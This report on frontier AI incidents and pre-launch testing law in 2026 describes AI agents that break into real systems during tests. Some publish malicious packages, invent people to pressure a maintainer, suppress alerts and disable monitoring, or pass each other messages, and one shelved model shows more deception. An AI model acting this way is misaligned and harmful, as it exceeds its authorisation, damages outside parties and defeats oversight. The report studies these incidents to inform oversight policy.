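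OpenAI therefore launched Sol without knowing what copies of it were about to do. Still, the public version was much less likely to behave this way. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than 100-fold. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but had not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

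### What METR was allowed to investigate

Two METR employees and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had records of about 1,300 agents but could not query the research model. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, and the agreed questions did not include how the behavior arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was removed, except where the report notes this.

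The records were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading account. METR also admitted that it had weighed the risk that its report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. The basic facts are still fairly well supported, because OpenAI's account agrees with them and METR traced most of the messages to particular agents.

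### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state is seeking civil penalties, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices.

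OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's incidents support that reply, but the reply doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI kept most of its cases from the public. California also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The signs in late May support this claim, and OpenAI has said that some early signals should have led it to act sooner.

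### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic began the search on July 23, found three break-ins the next day, and reported them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search had missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case dating from January.

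In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test setup had given it access. The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched in February. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database of customer or business records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

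Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). It withdrew that judgment in September, after showing each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies identified 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time during the incident. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task.

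Anthropic had seen no warning of misbehavior this severe in its audits before release. In a later simulation of the case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. METR agreed to investigate the four incidents over at least eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to records from outside the incident period. These are much better terms than METR had at OpenAI.

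### The UK AISI test

UK AISI had a similar problem between July 25 and 28. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in ten runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers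 gave similar results.

None of the agents had escaped. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off their classifiers to test their full capabilities. Its general security monitoring triggered an alert on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

Outside testing can therefore put people outside the test at risk, and independent testers need to contain a model as carefully as its developer does. UK AISI is adding tighter internet controls and monitors that can block actions as they happen. Anthropic has set security requirements for partners that test unreleased models that lack safeguards against hacking. These precautions cost money, which could make testing harder for small groups. They can also make tests less realistic if they cut off tools that a real attacker would have.

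### How long disclosure took

| Incident | Were the models public? | When it happened | Who disclosed it, and when | Delay from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Research model: no; GPT-5.6 Sol: yes, since July 9 | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 | 5 days; 10 days |
| Anthropic's first three | Mythos 5 and research model: no; Opus 4.7: probably not yet | April 2026 or later | Anthropic, July 30 | Up to 4 months |
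| Anthropic's fourth | Opus 4.6: not yet | January 2026 | Anthropic, September 9 | 7–8 months |
| UK AISI test | Mythos 5: selected users only; GPT-5.6 Sol: yes | July 25–28 | UK AISI, August 4 | 10 days |

The entry for Opus 4.7 is an inference from Anthropic's statement that all four incidents occurred in tests it regularly runs before release.

Most of the long delays came from failing to notice the incidents. OpenAI went public a day after it connected its agents to the attack, Anthropic took six days after finding its first three cases, and UK AISI took a week. Better monitoring would therefore have saved more time than a stricter publication deadline. But the table includes only incidents that someone chose to disclose, and California's figures suggest many others at OpenAI alone, though they may have been less serious.

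### Models held back

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused part of the training of the latest models it planned to launch. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI launched a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode is evidence that a developer can stop a launch because of its own test results, even when no law requires it to and the delay is costly. But OpenAI applied its own standards, which it could relax under commercial pressure.

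Axios reported on November 24 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

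Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since the main model involved was never meant to leave OpenAI. Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from what the model itself does while staff train, test or use it. It also denies independent researchers the public access through which they usually find problems.

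### What outsiders can see

Outsiders learn about internal models mostly from what companies choose to disclose. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws on Anthropic's documents. Those documents show that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it more widely as an agent, and that the most concerning behavior appeared only during later internal use. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

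Legal duties to report are narrow. California requires large developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that this duty did not cover the Hugging Face attack, because the law is limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of safety test. Developers report incidents to a state office, not to the public. They must also regularly send that office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The federal testing framework is voluntary.

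### Should oversight begin before launch?

The Hugging Face attack is a strong argument for starting oversight earlier. Agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving each other messages since May 12, two months before the attack. A waiting period before launch, however long, would not have covered the research model. METR had already warned when it tested GPT-5 that a model capable of sabotage is dangerous as soon as a company's staff begin using it.

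It is less clear that earlier outside testing would have prevented the attack. Anthropic's audits missed the behavior behind the company's own incidents, and outside testers might have missed it too. More tests in badly isolated environments could have caused more break-ins. OpenAI's main failures were not running monitors it already had and not acting on early signs. Rules on isolation, monitoring and incident reporting would have addressed these failures more directly than another round of tests.

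The money and expert time required are a serious objection to testing every internal model. Companies train research models that they never release, and a model keeps changing during training. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing in its six days at OpenAI. A frontier developer can afford that, but skilled outside investigators are scarce. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that fully investigating a single incident could take weeks or months. Testers are already short of time with the models that do launch, so it is hard to see how they could also test every research model.

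Companies also have reason to keep unreleased models secret. Records of how a model reasons can reveal how its developer trained it, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty direct excerpts. Wider access would raise the risk of unauthorized use, which happened with Mythos Preview. METR's visit to OpenAI suggests that companies could partly solve these problems by bringing investigators to the model and letting them publish their conclusions without most of the underlying records. This works only if the company cannot remove unwelcome findings.

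The hardest problem may be deciding when a duty should begin. A launch has a public date, but internal use might begin with one researcher's question or with thousands of agents writing the company's code. A rule that applied only before staff started using a model for work could have missed the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test.

One workable trigger would be the first time a sufficiently capable model can use software tools without supervision. OpenAI adopted a similar trigger after the attack, requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. A regulator could adopt such a threshold, but would have to rely on the developer to measure an unreleased model honestly. Regular reviews of each company, like METR's pilot in early 2026, need no trigger, but a company could train a dangerous model and start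 using it between reviews.

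## The UK AI Security Institute and the 2026 dispute over access

UK AISI can test closed models before launch only if their developers choose to provide access. In September 2026 it did not get access to Anthropic's latest model, reportedly because the White House wanted US agencies to test new American models first. British politicians were already arguing about whether the law should require independent testing, and the dispute gave both sides new evidence.

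### How the institute gets its models

The institute began testing models before launch within a few months of its founding in November 2023, according to progress reports on its blog. In April 2024, it signed an agreement with its US counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The two published joint pre-launch evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later. The institute also has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

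These arrangements are all voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could give it that power. The institute concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, but before launch it can choose only among those that developers offer.

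The institute's methods range from automatically graded questions to simulated company networks and attacks on safeguards by human experts. Some tests need human volunteers. In one, the institute asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For a study like this, researchers have to recruit participants and grade their work, so it would hardly fit into the three working days the institute had with Claude Opus 4.6.

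The UK AI Security Institute gives its findings to developers and publishes some of them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on tests of more than 30 systems, but it mostly combines the results and was not meant to compare particular models or developers. The summaries of the institute's blog posts up to then name only five models it had tested. The institute also keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret. Developers may share more with a tester that doesn't embarrass them, but a hospital choosing between two models can't find out which one resisted attack for longer.

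### What early access achieved

The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before launch, according to the government annual report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The figure doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers fixed in time. OpenAI's repairs to the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are the clearest examples of such fixes, although the institute had no time to check the final GPT-5.5 safeguards.

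The institute also measures how much expert effort is needed to get past a model's safeguards. For certain kinds of malicious request, it found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours.

This is real progress, but it applies only to the best-protected models and to some subjects. The institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. It is also impossible to tell how much the institute contributed to the improvement, since developers were strengthening their safeguards on their own.

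More recent results do not clearly continue the trend. The institute often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6, but had not completed one for Claude Fable 5 by its launch. These results are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the subjects and the testers' access may have differed. In February 2026, the institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As software takes over more of the search, the hours a human expert needs become a poorer guide to how long an attacker would take.

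If safeguards improve as much again, short access windows will become a bigger problem. Another 40-fold increase, from seven hours, would mean 280 hours of expert work. That would take one person seven working weeks, or a team of ten three and a half days if they could divide the work perfectly. A tester who stopped after three days might then report finding no universal jailbreak, when the main reason was a lack of time.

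### Washington asks to go first

The first sign of trouble came on September 9, 2026, when Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to UK AISI. Mythos 5.1 is the restricted version of Fable 5.1. People in Britain feared that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

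On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its position. The evidence is stronger for some of these events than for others.

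| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 | Confirmed: the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access |
| The White House asked companies to hold models back | Reported by Politico; an unnamed US official defended the policy and an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| Anthropic held Mythos 5.1 back because of the request | Likely: Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating wider access with the US government |
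| OpenAI complied | Not established: OpenAI declined to comment |
| The White House dropped the request | Reported by the Telegraph; US officials and the companies did not immediately comment |

It is less clear which other models the request affected. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22, but neither company confirmed this. The institute could test those models after launch, as any customer could. If Kelly is right, though, it missed the chance to report problems before launch and, probably, to test versions without safeguards.

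The US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A few months earlier, UK AISI had tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before launch, which fits that policy only if US agencies had seen the models first.

The aim of securing American systems doesn't explain why a British government tester had to wait, although it is reasonable for a model that is unusually good at hacking and resembles the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. Sharing a model with the institute doesn't give British companies or criminals access to it unless someone leaks or steals it. A US review also can't fully replace a British one, because a government's testers can use their own intelligence about threats to their country.

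The US reversal followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to the Telegraph's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) said the change allowed developers to share models without coming into conflict with the administration; the companies still decide whether to share them.

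### What the delay cost

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, which the institute was already without on September 9, 32 days before news of the reversal.

Part of this delay probably made little practical difference. UK AISI had paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its own incident in July, and it announced only on October 1, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that most testing could resume. Even with access to Mythos 5.1, it could not have run those tests in September. It could still have studied the model's safeguards and tendency to misbehave. On September 28, it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which in simulations carried out unauthorized attacks through shared software more often than earlier OpenAI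 models had. A similar study of Mythos 5.1 would have been useful, given what its predecessor did in July.

METR and Trajectory Labs still gave the public some independent evidence about the model, but neither has a government's knowledge of security threats.

A lasting rule that US agencies go first would do more damage. Suppose a developer has a model ready for outside testing 35 days before its planned launch. If both governments start testing then, each gets 35 days. If UK AISI has to wait while the US government takes the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, it gets five. The developer could postpone the launch to give it more time, but nothing requires that. Other countries that want their own tests could each add to the delay or have to share the remaining time.

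### Risks that arise before a model is finished

On October 12, the day after the reported reversal, the institute called for changes to how companies manage risk while building a model. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI wrote that rapid progress has outpaced several existing practices, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute said it wants to work with developers on best practice that could later become formal technical standards, and that it was not trying to impose requirements.

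As the Hugging Face attack showed, early access to a nearly finished model can come too late for these risks. The institute has begun to look further inside the companies, and in July it published early lessons from trying to defeat the monitors that frontier developers use internally. But this work requires even more cooperation than testing a model just before launch, because a company has to show outsiders how it operates and where its controls fail.

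The institute gave a stronger warning in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29. Burnham read parts of it to members of Parliament (MPs) the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Companies were using AI to build their next models, and the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

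### Calls for a British law

Pressure in Parliament for a law grew throughout the autumn. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for legislation in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and the lack of remedies for people harmed by AI, so its proposals went well beyond testing. According to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026), the committee wanted a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain.

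*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made the most direct case for compulsory access. The committee praised UK AISI but stressed that the institute is not a regulator. The committee argued that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute gets a model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

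The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. These included no legal right to access models, no required safety evidence before release, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or stop a model's deployment. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models. A right of access would address only the lack of access. If the institute found a serious danger in a model, someone would still need the power to delay its launch.

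Burnham prefers to start with international agreement. On November 30 he proposed four principles: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and using AI for good. The verifiers might work inside the companies. Britain will pursue these principles through its G20 presidency in 2027. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) notes that Burnham has kept open the option to introduce domestic protections before the talks end.

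On December 5, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models, including open-weight models, before commercial release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. She contrasted the institute's £80 million annual budget with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year, a ratio of about 1 to 25,000.

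The next day, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it legislated alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He argued that competition between the United States and China drives much of the race, and that rules are of little use if there is nobody to regulate. Officials also feared that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

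Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That power is probably the country's best source of leverage. A law could make early access for UK AISI a condition of selling a model to British customers, even if the developer is in California. But if the developer chose not to sell in Britain, or launched there months later, British companies would go without a useful product and defenders might lack a tool that attackers elsewhere already had.

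The September dispute weakens the claim that avoiding a testing law protects the institute's access, because Britain had no such law when the US government intervened. It also shows the limits of Byrne's answer. If the US government told a company not to share a model and British law required it to, the company might keep the model out of Britain. A testing law would be more useful against a developer that refused access for its own reasons, but much less useful against open-weight models from China, which people in Britain could download whatever the law required of the developer.

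Burnham told MPs that people in the leading labs had said intervention was needed. This makes it less likely that every developer would abandon Britain over a modest testing duty, although developers that support common global rules might not accept a separate British one. The burden on them would also depend on the law's design, since a duty to hand over a model a few weeks before launch would be much easier to plan for than a requirement to wait for official approval with no deadline.

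## Laws that tie duties to the release date: the EU, China, California and New York

Britain has no law on testing before launch, but the European Union, China, California and New York all have laws with duties tied to the date a model or service becomes public. Only China makes developers wait for officials to approve a launch. The EU requires a risk assessment before launch and usually outside testing as well. Its code of practice suggests allowing at least 20 business days for that testing. California requires developers to publish information, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027.

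### What the EU requires before launch

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, therefore gets the two extra years, but GPT-5 launched five days after the cutoff and had to comply from its release.

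The Act leaves the details to a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Companies that decline to sign the code, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. But the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that even following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

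A company that signs must write a framework, its general policy for managing serious risks, and finalize it at least two weeks before launch. One framework covers the whole company and usually exists long before a particular model is ready, so this deadline does not give testers two weeks with the model.

The company must then assess each model before launch. According to the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company identifies the risks, analyzes them and decides for itself whether they are acceptable, using criteria it has written. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

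By launch day, the developer must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model, including the test results and its reasons for going ahead. The developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides a shorter interim version and the office believes it is acting in good faith, so officials may see the full results three weeks after the public gets the model. The developer does not need the office to approve either version before launching.

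The code also covers changes to a model after launch. If a deliberate change undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. This rule might not have applied to the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI expected that change to be subtle.

### Outside testing and the 20 business days

The code requires qualified outside evaluators to test a model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed or had on the market before the code came out. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. A small update could qualify, but a model that sets new records on hacking tests could not use the exception for that risk.

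The second exception applies if the developer looks early for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The developer can then launch without outside tests, but it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is reasonable because skilled testers are scarce, but it could become a loophole if developers offered terms that good testers would refuse. The AI Office would therefore need to check how developers searched.

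The better-known 20-day figure comes from Appendix 3.4, which requires developers to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix bugs, run the tests and analyze the results. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The same standard applies to the developer's own teams and to outside evaluators.

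The figure is only an example, so a developer could argue that five days were enough for a simple test, and a tester could argue that a new kind of experiment needed forty. But the assessment must be complete before launch, so a developer that follows the example has to give testers access at least four working weeks before release. The Commission does not appear to have ruled on whether any of the shorter testing times miclchen collected was too short.

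The code is also flexible about the access testers get. It lists the model's chain of thought, its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards, but requires them only "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues proposed their access levels partly because the code doesn't define that term.

After launch, developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, unless a similarly safe model is already available for such testing. They also may not take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules. Under those rules, testers may have to wait up to 30 business days to publish, or longer if publication would raise a serious risk. These requirements could bring more findings to light after launch, but some would be published six weeks after testers reached them.

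### What the AI Office can enforce, and what it has done

For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, access models for evaluation, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the Commission can fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, usually after talks in which the developer can offer binding commitments.

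The European Commission can evaluate a model before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But it isn't required to, and a developer doesn't have to wait for the result.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. More than 30 companies received them, mostly ones that were not already in informal contact with the office, according to Cornelißen. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

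The office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered about their models' break-ins were insufficient. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The answers could show whether the office considers a few days of outside testing enough.

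By December 6, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No fine or recall under these rules appears to be public.

The two cases may depend on an exemption for research. Lawyers argue that it puts the break-ins outside the Act because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Under the code, companies are expected to manage risks throughout development, which supports the Commission's side, but the code is voluntary and can't extend the law. The Commission may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol than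 over OpenAI's unreleased research model, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Staffing could limit enforcement more than the law does. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the office's enforcement powers began. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. With so few people, the office would then have to divide its attention among many models far from the frontier.

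The EU has since amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the amendment passed, explained that this delay would not directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate nonconsensual sexually explicit content or child abuse material from December 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That date is eleven months after Grok's image editing caused this kind of harm.

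### China: officials must clear the service

China regulates when an AI service can open to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes general chatbots. The developer applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the national office makes the final decision. Although China calls this a filing, a developer can't lawfully open the service until it is complete.

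The developer carries out the assessment or hires another firm to do it. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, set the main tests and became the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The table gives the 2024 figures.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
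| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The document lists 31 risks, mostly concerning content, including undermining state power or national unity, discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. None of the four checks measures whether a model can break into computers or help someone make a pathogen, so a chatbot capable of hacking could still pass. A 2023 draft told developers to pay attention to such dangers, and to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but set no test for them.

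Chinese officials also test the services themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they asked each model many questions, often about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping, and reviewed its training data. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that its model had failed at first for unclear reasons and that the whole process had taken months. This shows how an approval requirement can delay a launch without a fixed end date, though one company's experience can't establish a typical duration. Even so, regulators had completed filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

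A company that opens a service without complying risks a warning, an order to correct the problem or a suspension. The rules don't cover developers that offer no service to the public in mainland China, and putting weights on a download site may not count as offering one. Someone who later builds a public Chinese chatbot on those weights does need a filing. The 2024 document also required services built on another company's model to use a model that had completed its own filing, which gave open-weight developers a commercial reason to apply. But people abroad can download the weights without waiting for a filing, so the system offers them little protection. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 appears to have been its own decision.

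### California and New York: publish a report at launch

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. On or before launch day, a developer must publish a transparency report, including the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A large developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that it used none.

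Many system cards already contain most of this information, so the law's main effect on launches is to stop companies from dropping these reports or publishing them weeks after release.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It is unclear what would count as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. It is hard to punish a company for not pausing if it promised only to consider it, so fines give companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

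The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the final law. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing approval, but the state could have punished a reckless launch. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The technology industry had also pressed for changes, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

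The final version of New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law and drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Requiring a new report after a substantial modification is useful because models change often after launch. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

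New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and California gives them 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists EU deadlines that depend on the harm, including two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A short deadline helps only if the law covers the incident, and California's law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. New York's could have the same gap because it borrows some of California's key definitions.

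The Trump administration opposes separate state rules. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and no court appears to have blocked it or California's law. If a court did, the public would lose reports and incident deadlines, but testers would be no worse off because neither law guarantees them time to test.

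### A waiting period, an approval requirement or disclosure?

| | EU | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required before or at launch | Risk assessment and report | Security assessment and completed filing | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| Who tests | Developer and usually outsiders | Developer or a firm it hires, then officials | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |
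| Time | At least 20 business days, as an example | No fixed period; one company reported months | None | None |
| Possible penalties | Fines, restrictions, recall | Warnings, orders, suspension | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Duties: August 2025; enforcement: August 2026 | August 2023 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Suppose a developer has a model more capable than any it has released. It gives the model to outside testers on Monday, March 1, 2027, and wants to launch it two weeks later, on March 15.

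In California and New York, a developer can launch a model once it has published the required report. The laws there require disclosure, so they allow the launch whether or not anyone outside the company has tested the model.

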